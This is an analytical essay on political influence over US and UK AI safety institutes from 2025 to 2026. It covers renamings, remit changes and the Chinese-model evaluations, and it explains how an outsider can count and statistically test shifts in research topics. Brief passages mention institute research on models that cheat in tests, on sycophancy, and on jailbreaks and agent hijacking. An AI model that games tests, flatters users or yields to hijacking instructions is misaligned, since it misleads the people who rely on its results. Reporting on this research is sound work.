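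NIST's earlier agreement encouraged members to work on discriminatory behaviour in models related to gender, race, age or economic inequality. The new agreement still covers bias, but it replaced this list with ideological bias. A model's political slant is legitimate to measure, and supporters of the change could also say that the old list was already political, as the Republican platform did when it accused Biden's order of imposing "radical left-wing ideas" on AI. An investigator doesn't have to decide which list was better to conclude that politicians are choosing which biases to study, if the list changes weeks after an inauguration and uses the new president's words.

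Secondhand accounts made the change sound larger than it was. Biometric Update wrote that NIST had told partner scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives, whereas Wired reported only that the terms no longer appeared in a list of expected skills. An order to rewrite objectives would affect a member's own research, while a shorter skills list mostly affects who joins and what they offer. Smith's article also relies on Wired, so several articles about the agreement may amount to one source. Anyone who wants to rely on the wording should ask a member organisation for both versions of the agreement.

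The effect on the consortium's work is almost impossible to measure from outside. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so there is no baseline for comparison. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reported that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists as well as their partners. This brings the directive closer to the research but does not show that it changed any results.

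### The loss of "safety" in June 2025

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the US institute's first change of name on 3 June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

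The new name is weak evidence of anything more specific. Five days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a different name. If its sources were right, "safety" was in the planned name until the last week, when somebody removed it or chose another office's proposal. "Innovation" was also already a theme under the old name. In NIST's 2024 announcement of the institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, called safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation".

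The institute's list of tasks is more informative than its name. The institute kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie's organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for AI safeguards and had a reason to stress continuity, but the old and new tasks do overlap.

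Lutnick told the institute to focus on "demonstrable risks". That wording could exclude dangers nobody has yet observed, such as a future system escaping human control, or it could be an ordinary request for evidence. The projects managers approve will show which reading they adopted.

The tasks also differ by country. Lutnick assigned the institute to look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, but gave it no matching task for American ones. The introduction to the same statement mentions vulnerabilities in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", so staff could justify testing both. But an institute that worked through the list would publish more about the faults of foreign models, even if every test were honest. An investigator who finds such an imbalance should attribute it to the published remit before suspecting that anyone tampered with results.

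The department said Lutnick acted "under the direction of President Trump". There is a little evidence that the idea was not his own. Fortune (2025) reported that he was full of praise for NIST, particularly its AI work, at his Senate confirmation hearing. This evidence is weak because nominees are usually polite about the agencies they hope to run.

### An order to edit a finished document

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST published it in January 2023 after workshops, drafts and rounds of public comment. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, rather than the institute, leads the work, but both have the same parent department and president.

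In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and take out any references to climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

Ordering the deletion of named topics from published technical guidance goes further than changing an institute's remit. A president who chooses next year's subjects is giving direction, but this order comes close to interference because it cites no fault in the evidence behind those topics. The case for calling it interference is weaker because the framework contains advice rather than test results, and because the White House gave the order openly.

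NIST could obey the order narrowly or broadly. The framework summary that NIST still reproduces warns that AI can "exacerbate inequitable or undesirable outcomes" and mentions harm to the environment and the planet. Removing these phrases would leave most of the guide intact. But the summary also lists fairness, with "harmful biases managed", as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, and the order does not mention fairness or bias. If the revised version drops fairness and bias anyway, staff or their managers will have gone beyond their instructions, which would be rare written evidence of anticipatory self-censorship.

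That test has to wait for the revised framework, and there is no sign that NIST had issued it by early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the order. In March 2026, a NIST presentation still listed the deletions among the agency's tasks (NIST, 2026). In June, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page offered version 1.0 for download and described it as "being revised". In August, NIST still called the new version "in progress".

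Organisations that downloaded the framework from NIST in summer 2026 still got the 2023 text. Staff may be resisting a revision, or NIST may be repeating the slow consultation that produced the first version. A general staff shortage is a less convincing explanation, because in April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a companion guide on AI in critical infrastructure.

In the Action Plan, the White House also asked NIST to consider turning Guardians of Forensic Evidence, a programme for evaluating deepfake detection, into a formal guideline. But four months earlier, Wired had taken the edits to the consortium agreement as a sign of less interest in deepfakes. The plan also called for research on whether Chinese models repeat "Chinese Communist Party talking points", to be published "as appropriate". As in Lutnick's list, the choice of subject makes critical findings about one country's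 models more likely, and "as appropriate" lets someone decide which findings are published.

### The consortium's return in 2026

On 29 May 2026, NIST gave the consortium a new name, the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, and invited new members. According to The National, the Biden administration had asked for the consortium to support "safe and trustworthy AI". Its new focus was measurement, innovation and adoption, along with promoting the use of American AI. NIST cited the January 2025 executive order and the Action Plan as its authority, so the source of the new direction is documented. Existing members had to sign an amended agreement.

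The list of six task groups is the best evidence against simple suppression. One group supports a toolkit for assessing the "risks and impacts" of AI. Another is restarting earlier work on chemical and biological security. A third, called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, will look for solutions to misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. NIST announced this work on misinformation ten months after the White House told it to remove the topic from the risk framework.

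The group on bias is weaker counter-evidence than its title suggests. It works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and its stated goal is the "confident, effective use" of language models for intelligence analysis. Analysts need to know whether a chatbot repeats falsehoods, which is a different question from whether a hiring tool discriminates against older applicants. The agreement before March 2025 would have encouraged members to study the second question too. The group's existence shows that NIST staff can still use the words "bias" and "misinformation", but it doesn't show that they can study every subject those words used to cover. The description of the group on risks and impacts doesn't restrict it to intelligence analysis, so its output will be the better test, though NIST didn't expect activity to resume in earnest until August 2026.

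The amended agreement may also make changes harder to discover. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may describe the consortium in public only with a set paragraph, which gives its purpose as "innovative and secure development and use of AI". NIST warns that it will "take appropriate action" against members who say more, and asks them to submit opinion articles for clearance. These rules discourage members from reporting that NIST has dropped a project, and members are among the few outsiders who could. A federal laboratory also has an ordinary reason for such rules, since companies like to imply that the government has endorsed their products. An investigator should compare the publicity clauses in the 2023 and 2025 agreements before concluding that the rules have tightened.

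### What the "super intelligence" order changed

Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order Trump signed on 29 September 2026 covers official documents and communications. Stanciuc (2026) added in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The US institute then took its third name, CAISSI.

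Apart from the new name, the institute's remit has barely changed. The six tasks on NIST's current page for the institute match Lutnick's from June 2025, except that "SI" has replaced "AI" and two mentions of the Information Technology Laboratory as a partner now read "NIST staff". The change to "NIST staff" may reflect an internal reorganisation or a wish for shorter sentences, and it doesn't affect which risks the institute studies. The replacement of "AI" with "SI" is incomplete, since the page still lists an assessment of a Chinese model under the name CAISI.

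The White House's new vocabulary reached a scientific document within six weeks. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft guide to attacks on machine-learning systems as an "SI Report", and the announcement used "SI systems" throughout. But the guide's subject, attacks and the defences against them, has nothing to do with the name. NASA adopted the term too, so NIST's use of it is not evidence that the Commerce Department put special pressure on its scientists.

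A keyword count of NIST documents containing "artificial intelligence" will fall suddenly after September 2026, although the work may be exactly the same. Converting "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence" to one term before counting avoids this problem. The same precaution applies to quotations from live pages, because NIST's invitation to join the consortium now describes its aim as a "measurement science for super intelligence", which a careless reader could mistake for a new research programme.

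### Britain's claim that nothing had changed

When Peter Kyle, then the UK secretary of state at DSIT, changed the institute's remit, he also denied that its work would change. He announced its new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to DSIT's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but Kyle also promised in the release that its work "won't change".

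Ten days later, Kyle (2025) went further in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament. He said the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and that the institute's work did not centre on free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". In a letter to a committee chair the same day, he again used the future tense, writing that the institute "will not focus" on such issues. This suggests that someone was doing or planning such work, since a minister would otherwise have no need to rule it out.

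The obvious document to check is the institute's 2023 founding paper. In it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology included assessing "societal impacts" in the first of the institute's three core functions. The department also listed societal impacts among four areas for early evaluations, specifically including "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination". Its suggestions for possible research projects included techniques for finding bias in training data and ways to reduce the filter bubbles that personalised assistants might create. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, as saying the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

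Kyle's claim about bias was therefore wrong about the official remit, but it may have been right about how staff spent their time. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute since it opened, said in the press release that its focus had been on security "from the start". The founding paper contained only a forecast that early tests would "likely" cover the four areas, and a young institute could have neglected one of them. The institute's publications from before February 2025 can show whether it did.

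Kyle's statement about freedom of speech was better supported, because the founding paper does not list the subject among the institute's priorities. But this makes the announcement stranger, since governments seldom promise that a body will stay out of a subject it was never assigned. Kyle may have wanted to reassure people who suspected AI safety institutes of censorship, a charge Lutnick made in Washington less than four months later.

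A new name can also make a change look larger than it is. Most of the institute's old remit survived the change from "safety" to "security", because Kyle used "security" to cover chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The letter also left open the possibility of risks "from the models themselves". The clearest loss was in the study of societal harms such as bias. The founding paper had defined AI security narrowly, as the protection of AI systems from attack, theft and leaks, and AI safety broadly, as the prevention of any harm from AI, including psychological and economic harm. Applying those definitions to the new name would wrongly suggest that the institute had given up nearly everything except computer security.

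Kyle argued that DSIT was already addressing bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. An outsider can test this by checking whether those programmes do what the institute would have done. Kyle himself said the Challenge supports the development of solutions to bias. Funding solutions is useful, but it does not replace a government team that has early access to leading models and reports how biased they are. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told The Independent it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms.

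The dates help separate the possible causes. Labour won the general election in July 2024 and Kyle took charge of DSIT at once, but the announcement came seven months later. If Labour had simply disliked the old remit, it could have rewritten it within weeks. The change came less than four weeks after Trump's inauguration and, as Fortune noted, days after a Paris summit where Vice President JD Vance called for less AI regulation and the US and UK declined to sign the declaration.

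The timing is weaker evidence of a wish to align with Washington than it looks. The Munich conference takes place every February and suits a minister with a security announcement, so the announcement followed the Paris summit closely partly because of when the two events were scheduled. The government had also published an AI growth plan a few weeks earlier, and it announced an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release as the new name. A department trying to attract AI companies would have had its own reason to drop a contentious subject.

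In his letter, Kyle also gave a scientific reason, citing a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in capabilities relevant to national security. That trend is a good argument for adding staff and tests in that area, but it does not explain why the government needed to exclude bias by name.

Andy Burnham became the next prime minister in July 2026. The institute moved departments but was still called the AI Security Institute that November. Its name did not change when either new prime minister took office. The turn towards security looks more like a settled preference in government than one leader's project, although nobody may have had time to reconsider it during four months of reorganisation.

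### Pressure on a body that ministers cannot instruct

Kyle could give the UK institute orders because it was part of the department. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, is a charity with its own board, and much of its money comes through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder. A minister who wants such a body to change its work has to persuade it, and those efforts sometimes leave a record.

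In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the Turing's chair, Doug Gurr, that defence and national security should be at the core of its work. He also suggested that it might need different leaders to do this and raised a possible review of its longer-term funding. The request concerned research subjects, so its content was direction. But a board that reads about its mission and its funding in the same letter will not treat the part about its mission as merely advice. Within five months the same minister had pushed both the Turing and the UK institute towards security, which suggests that the preference came from him or his department rather than from either body's research.

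The chief executive announced her departure that September, after months of unrest among staff. In 2026 UKRI published the results of an independent review in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The panel praised the Turing's science but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core", which is nearly what Kyle had asked for.

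The panel may have reached this view on its own, since the Turing's management problems were real. But poor value for money is not by itself a reason to favour defence over, say, health. UKRI also answered to DSIT when Kyle wrote, so the review is not fully independent confirmation that he was right. To weigh the two explanations, an investigator would want any submissions from DSIT and the panel's terms of reference, which would show whether UKRI had specified security before the panel began.

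UKRI gave the Turing and its incoming chief executive until September 2026 to produce a plan, which independent assessors would examine. The panel also recommended "reinstating external scientific advice and scrutiny". "Reinstating" implies that such advice had lapsed, and a board without outside scientists is poorly placed to argue with a minister about which science matters.

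## Counting the topics an institute studies and the ones it drops

In February 2025, Kyle promised that the UK institute's work would not change. In July 2025, the White House told the US institute to study Chinese models. An outsider can check both statements against the institutes' later publications. They can list every output, give each one a topic, and compare each topic's share before and after the political event.

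### Building and coding the list

The list should include everything the institute released, not just work on the topic that seems to have disappeared. One web page rarely covers it all. For the US institute, NIST keeps a list of news items, while CAISI has a separate research blog with posts on subjects such as models that cheat in tests. Other research appears only in journals, at conferences or on preprint servers, and searching by author affiliation will find much of it. Archived copies of the institute's pages can show items it has since taken down.

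The same research often appears several times. The UK institute published its persuasion study in the journal *Science* and described it in a blog post, and both institutes posted their joint evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Counting each study once prevents a well-publicised topic from appearing to have more research than it does. Separating research from announcements also helps, since a new partnership reveals little about what researchers are doing.

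The investigator writes down rules for assigning topics before reading the reports. For the invented institute in Halden's ministry, one rule might be: "Code a report as 'effects on users' if its main result concerns what a chatbot does to people's beliefs, feelings or health. Code fraud as crime." The rules must also cover whether a report can have two topics and whether a passing mention counts. Coders should read the full text if they can, because a study of medical advice to women may have a title about "response quality".

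Two people then code every report separately, ideally from copies without dates, so that they don't unconsciously find what they expect after the minister's arrival. Simple agreement between them can flatter the rules. Suppose each coder marks 7 of 40 reports as being about effects on users, and they agree on 36 reports, or 90 percent. Two people marking reports at random at that rate would already agree about 71 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

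kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.65

Researchers usually consider 0.65 adequate but not excellent. The four disputed reports are worth discussing because they show where the rules are vague. The investigator should publish the counts with and without them.

The comparison also has to allow for the time it takes to complete and publish a study. If a typical study at Halden's institute lasts nine months, the investigator can treat the minister's first nine months as a separate transition period, or date each study by when it started, which may be clear from a preregistration or the dates of data collection. The transition period is still useful evidence, because if reports on one topic stop within weeks of the minister's arrival, somebody probably held back nearly finished work.

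### Counting climate terms on government websites

The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network that has monitored US government websites since Donald Trump's first election, did a similar count on a much larger scale. In *Visualizing changes to US federal environmental agency websites, 2016–2020*, Nost and other members of the network (2021) compared archived copies of federal environmental agencies' web pages. They estimated that use of the term "climate change" fell by 38 percent over those years and found that the public lost access to as much as 20 percent of the Environmental Protection Agency's website.

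The comparison between agencies is the most useful part of their design for studying influence. The websites of Cabinet agencies, which are closest to the president, changed more than those of other agencies, and highly visible pages changed more than obscure ones. Routine housekeeping would more likely have started with old pages that few people visit. A general loss of interest in climate change would not explain why Cabinet agencies' websites changed more.

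The network counted what agencies told the public, though, and a scientist can keep studying rising seas after a press officer deletes the phrase from a home page. Coding reports by topic measures the research more directly, but it gives the investigator far less data, since an AI institute may publish 20 reports in a year and an environmental agency has thousands of pages.

### Why small numbers mislead

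Suppose that 6 of the 20 reports Halden's institute published before the new minister took office were about effects on users, but only 1 of the 20 it published afterwards was, excluding the transition period. The drop from 30 percent to 5 percent looks like strong evidence of the ministry's influence.

Fisher's exact test checks how easily chance could produce such a fall, and it works even for very small samples. There are 40 reports, 7 of them on the topic. If the topic had nothing to do with the minister, any 7 of the 40 would be equally likely to be those reports. The test counts the ways of choosing 7 that put at least 6 in the earlier group, and divides by all the ways of choosing 7. With C(n, k) as the number of ways to choose k items from n:

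p = [C(20,6) × C(20,1) + C(20,7)] ÷ C(40,7) = 852,720 ÷ 18,643,560 ≈ 0.046

A fall at least this large would therefore happen by chance about 5 times in 100. This one-sided result is fair only if the investigator predicted a fall before seeing the data, perhaps because the minister had promised one. An investigator who would have been equally interested in a rise should use the two-sided result, about 9 times in 100.

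The result is also fragile, because the one-sided p doubles to 0.09 if the coders decide that one of the six earlier reports was about fraud. When ten topics are tested at the usual threshold of 0.05 and none has changed, the chance that at least one will appear to have changed can be as high as 40 percent. Even a small p is evidence only against chance, so other explanations, such as a specialist's departure, remain possible.

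### The UK institute after the renaming

The UK institute, which calls itself UK AISI, had 97 posts in its blog index by late October 2026. It published 25 of them before the announcement of 14 February 2025 and 72 after. The institute labels most posts by team or subject, and one label, "Human Influence", covers work on how AI affects people's beliefs and behaviour. But 27 posts have no label, so the table also gives counts based on titles and summaries.

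| What counts | Before (25 posts) | After (72 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| "Human Influence" label | 1 (4%) | 4 (6%) |
| Studies or research plans on effects on people and society | 1 (4%) | 6 (8%) |
| The same, plus related grants and partnerships | 2 (8%) | 8 (11%) |
| Crime, other than pure hacking | 0 | 3 (4%) |

Work on societal effects did not shrink by any of these measures, so the counts don't support the idea that the institute abandoned the field. No second coder has checked the counts, however, and another coder might include a study they leave out, of what 177,000 tools for AI agents are used for. One of the six later studies measured how much AI raises productivity at work, a question that suits a department with a growth mission, and leaving it out lowers the share to 7 percent. The numbers are also too small for a difference of one or two posts to be meaningful.

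Allowing for lag does not change that. Excluding the first six months after the announcement leaves 58 posts, including all four labelled "Human Influence." One, from September 2025, was about whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, a bold subject for an institute whose minister had told it to stay away from freedom of speech. In the persuasion study, published in December, UK AISI found that how developers train and prompt a model after its initial training affects its persuasiveness more than its size does. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

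A study published in *Science* may well have begun before the announcement, so the posts from 2026 are better evidence that the institute was still starting such work. In April 2026, the institute published research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In June it released a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. Both appeared more than a year after the institute's name changed.

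The institute also continued to study emotional reliance on AI. In the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, UK AISI wrote that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. The report's section on societal impacts also covered persuasion and the growing use of AI to research political issues. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the institute's studies of nearly 100,000 people, Gausen described a pattern resembling addiction, in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. The institute let a researcher present this finding in public even though it is unwelcome to companies that sell companion chatbots.

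Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* described the Trends Report's results on hacking, software, biology and autonomy but left out those on persuasion and emotional support. An investigator who coded the institute's work from press articles would have wrongly concluded that the institute had dropped its societal research.

The institute's plans after the renaming are consistent with its output. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, names six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, "Societal Resilience" (the effects of widespread AI use on the economy and society) and "Human Influence". The institute also wrote that it had adjusted its programme partly in response to "government and international priorities", so it openly acknowledges some outside direction. It added that it could not publish its full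 methods and objectives because the work was sensitive. Any count of its publications will therefore underrepresent its secret work, most of which probably concerns weapons and hacking.

### Whether there was any bias research to drop

None of the 97 titles and summaries mentions bias, before or after the announcement. However, *AI safeguards can easily be broken, UK Safety Institute finds* (Milmo, 2024), in the *Guardian*, reported that the institute's early findings included biased results from AI systems, although some of that evidence came from other researchers. The institute's blog index summarises a post from the same day in one sentence, which mentions "recent demonstrations" but not bias, so a search of titles and summaries would miss the work.

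Even so, bias was a small part of what the institute published in its first year. Its posts from that year are mostly about hacking, biology, safeguards, testing methods and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). So Kyle was broadly right about what the institute had published when he said its work did not centre on bias.

Excluding bias from the remit may still have mattered. The institute published more than three posts a month after the announcement, compared with about two before it, and could have used some of that extra capacity for research on bias. Counting publications cannot reveal studies that nobody started. One possible check is to examine the institute's grants for research on systemic AI safety, because it invited applications in October 2024, under the old remit, and announced the 20 winners in April 2025, under the new one. If the call welcomed research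 on bias and reviewers rated such proposals highly, but none received money, the ministerial decision would be a likely reason. The applications and scores are internal, so seeing them would take a disclosure request.

Comparison with institutes in other countries can show whether the field as a whole had moved away from studying bias. Japan's AI Safety Institute included fairness among the ten evaluation topics in its 2024 *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*. In February 2025, the month of Kyle's announcement, Singapore's technology regulator published results from a challenge in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in language models. Both governments had economic missions of their own and still considered bias useful to test. But both documents were published before or around the time of the British change, so they don't show whether Japan or Singapore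 narrowed its work afterwards.

Later evidence from abroad is harder to use because the institutes work together. In July 2025 the UK institute described a joint international exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The network behind such exercises also dropped "safety" from its name. The UK agenda of May 2025 calls it the Network of AISIs, but by February 2026 it was the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. If Japan and Singapore now publish less on bias, they may be following the same partners.

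### Changes the UK counts can barely detect

Kyle, the minister, told the institute in writing to work on criminal misuse. Within about five months it published a post on how AI will enable future crimes, and it later published posts on child sexual abuse material and fraud. These posts took the count from 0 of 25 to 3 of 72, which gives a one-sided Fisher p of about 0.40, so even a change the minister ordered is not statistically significant. A statistically insignificant result from an institute this size is therefore very weak evidence that nothing changed.

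Another of Kyle's instructions, to take a leading role in testing models from any country, took much longer to show up in publications. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, says Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a standalone UK assessment. The assessment came in July 2026, 17 months after the instruction. The institute may have tested Chinese models privately in the meantime. But a researcher who compared only the first year after the letter with the year before would have concluded that the institute had ignored the minister.

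### Five evaluations of Chinese models

By August 2026 the US institute had published five evaluations of Chinese models, few enough to read in full. Each covers a model, or family of models, with downloadable weights. The table shows which kinds of test each evaluation included, where "narratives" means repetition of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points.

| Model | Published | Capabilities | Security or safeguards | Narratives |
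|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK) | July 2026 | Cyber only | Cyber only | No |

American officials were measuring narratives in Chinese models before the White House asked for it in its July 2025 Action Plan. Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) reported on 10 July, before the plan came out, that the State and Commerce Departments were using a standard set of questions in Chinese and English. According to The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, officials scored whether a model engaged with each question and, if it did, how closely its answer matched Beijing's position. An internal memo said DeepSeek's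 model often praised Beijing's commitment to "stability and social harmony" when asked about Tiananmen Square.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first published results. The institute compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives". The announcement gives no underlying rates, so a ratio of four could mean 40 percent against 10 or 4 percent against 1. NIST presented the evaluation as a response to the Action Plan, and Lutnick said in the announcement that "American AI dominates".

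The second evaluation, of Kimi K2 Thinking, was much more precise. CAISI asked an expanded set of questions in four languages and reported the average share of party talking points that each model's answers agreed with. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. These scores can't be compared with those in the September report because the questions had changed. CAISI seems unlikely to drop the measure soon, since it had just expanded and translated the questions.

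The next report nonetheless had no tests of narratives. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks of ability in April 2026 and reported on 1 May that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. The report also left out jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and hijacking, in which hidden instructions take over an AI agent. The July report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, brought back tests of hijacking and safeguards but not of narratives.

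The later reports included some findings favorable to Chinese models. In September 2025 the institute reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in May 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) described the model as probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models, although it answered sensitive biology questions far more readily than American models did. A department that filtered evaluations to promote American AI would have had good reason to remove the favorable findings on cost and hijacking.

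### Khanna's complaint

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick about the missing measure on 13 August 2026. In the letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), Khanna complained that the institute had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He quoted the Action Plan's instruction to research and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of both. He asked Lutnick to say by 1 September whether the institute would test future Chinese models for party talking points. No public reply from Lutnick is known.

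Khanna belongs to the opposition and relied on press reports, including one in the *South China Morning Post*, but the evaluations support his main point. None of the three reports published in 2026 includes results on narratives. This doesn't establish what he called a "refusal to publish", because the institute may have suppressed the results or never run the tests.

Counting reports without reading them can hide the gap. The Just Security article credits the institute with five reports that found security weaknesses and "deep ideological alignment" with the party, but only the first two tested ideology. It also says the institute has found this alignment deepening with every new Chinese model, across several languages. The internal memo from 2025 made a similar claim. The published figures for Kimi K2 Thinking don't support it, because that model scored about the same in Chinese as an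 earlier DeepSeek model and lower in English. Without newer figures, nobody outside government can say which account is right.

Fisher's test doesn't help here. The measure appears in both of the first two reports and in none of the next three. That is the most extreme pattern possible for five reports with two positives, and p is still 0.10. The investigator also noticed the break only after reading the reports, and so had not chosen an event to test in advance. With so few documents, it is better to check each explanation against the reports' contents and dates.

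### Testing explanations for the missing measure

Length alone did not decide what the institute included. A wish for shorter, faster reports could explain why the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation covered only ability and cost, but it doesn't explain the GLM-5.2 report, which runs to 21 pages and describes several kinds of safeguard test in detail. The brief Kimi K2 report had covered narratives but not hijacking.

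The Kimi K3 evaluation deserves less weight than the other two. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the model's hosting limited the institutes to a selection of cyber tests, and they published a week after the model's release. The evaluation was also a joint project with an institute whose minister had told it to avoid questions of free speech. Either the practical limits or the minister's instruction is enough to account for the gap.

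The dates rule out some political explanations. The measure was already missing on 1 May, so neither the halt on publications in June nor the director's resignation in July, which Khanna mentions, can have caused the omission. The institute evaluated V4 Pro in April, the same month that the administration removed another director after four days. Turmoil in the leadership could have led staff to drop a politically sensitive test. A general staff shortage is less likely, given how much work went into the GLM-5.2 report, but one specialist's departure could have been enough.

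Outside testers have found that some Chinese models still avoid political topics, so there was still something to report. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported in October 2026 that Qwen, a popular family of models from Alibaba, still avoided Tiananmen Square. That month Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, described a test in which the evaluation company Vals AI put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models in several languages. The measure was therefore still practical for a private company.

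The US institute may also have tested GLM-5.2 and found that it criticised the Chinese government freely, which would have been awkward for officials who had warned about Chinese propaganda. Some Chinese models did criticise their government freely in Vals AI's tests. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, a newer model from the maker of GLM-5.2, began its answer with "Yes". There is no evidence that the institute got a similar result, but the possibility is worth checking because the department's promotional mission is otherwise a poor explanation for the omission. Officials who want customers to choose American AI should be glad to publish evidence that its rivals repeat party propaganda.

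The institute may also have decided that narratives mattered less than hacking. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported that a model built from a DeepSeek model acknowledged the detention camps for Uyghurs that the original denied. If developers can remove the censorship so easily, an evaluator with limited time might reasonably turn to other dangers. The article appeared almost three months after the measure disappeared, so it can't have prompted the decision, although the institute's researchers may already have known that the censorship could be removed.

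Diplomacy is another possible explanation, since a White House that wanted better relations with Beijing might prefer not to publish scores for communist propaganda. But officials with that aim would probably have objected to the other findings too, and in July the institute published unflattering results about Chinese models' safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. The explanation works only if officials thought Beijing would mind accusations of propaganda much more than accusations of lax security, which is possible.

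The omission is therefore better established than its cause. It goes against a published presidential instruction, so staff can't simply have been following the Action Plan, unless someone decided that publication was not "appropriate". Another possibility is that the State Department, which helped run the original tests, has taken them over. The Commerce Department could settle much of this by disclosing whether anyone ran the narrative questions on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and who chose the contents of each report.

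Outsiders can find out what the tests would have shown without waiting for the department. The institute described its method in the full DeepSeek report, and anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and ask it similar questions in the same four languages. A high score would make it harder to believe that the institute had nothing to report, while a low score would leave open whether the institute saw the same result and preferred not to publish it.

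## Finding reports that were delayed, withheld or removed

Counting topics works only for reports that an institute has released. An outsider looking for a report that was finished but withheld needs some reason to expect it, such as a promise to publish it, a regular publication schedule or an account from someone who helped write it. Showing that a report is missing is usually much easier than showing why it is missing.

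### Ways to find a missing report

Institutes and their parent departments promise future work in plans, contracts, executive orders and requests for comment. An investigator can list each promise with its due date and check the list every month. For example, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, the web page for the ARIA testing programme, promised to post the pilot's documents, software and reports in a table, where anyone could check what had appeared. The request for comments on NIST's draft uplift guide also gives outsiders reason to expect a final version. If a promise has no date, the investigator can estimate one from how long similar documents took.

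Gaps are easiest to notice in a regular series. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a weekly scientific report. In January 2025 it missed an issue for the first time, according to the Democratic minority on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025). AI institutes publish irregularly, so two months without a publication may not be a sign that a report was delayed or withheld.

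Outside co-authors, contractors, invited testers and the companies whose models an institute tested often know what it has finished. For example, KFF Health News' *Trump Administration's Halt of CDC's Weekly Scientific Report Stalls Bird Flu Studies* used an email from a Michigan state epidemiologist who had proposed a report on people who might have given bird flu to their cats. The CDC's journal had accepted the report, but an order to pause communications put it on hold. The investigator should ask each participant whether they saw a finished draft themselves, when, and who told them it would not appear.

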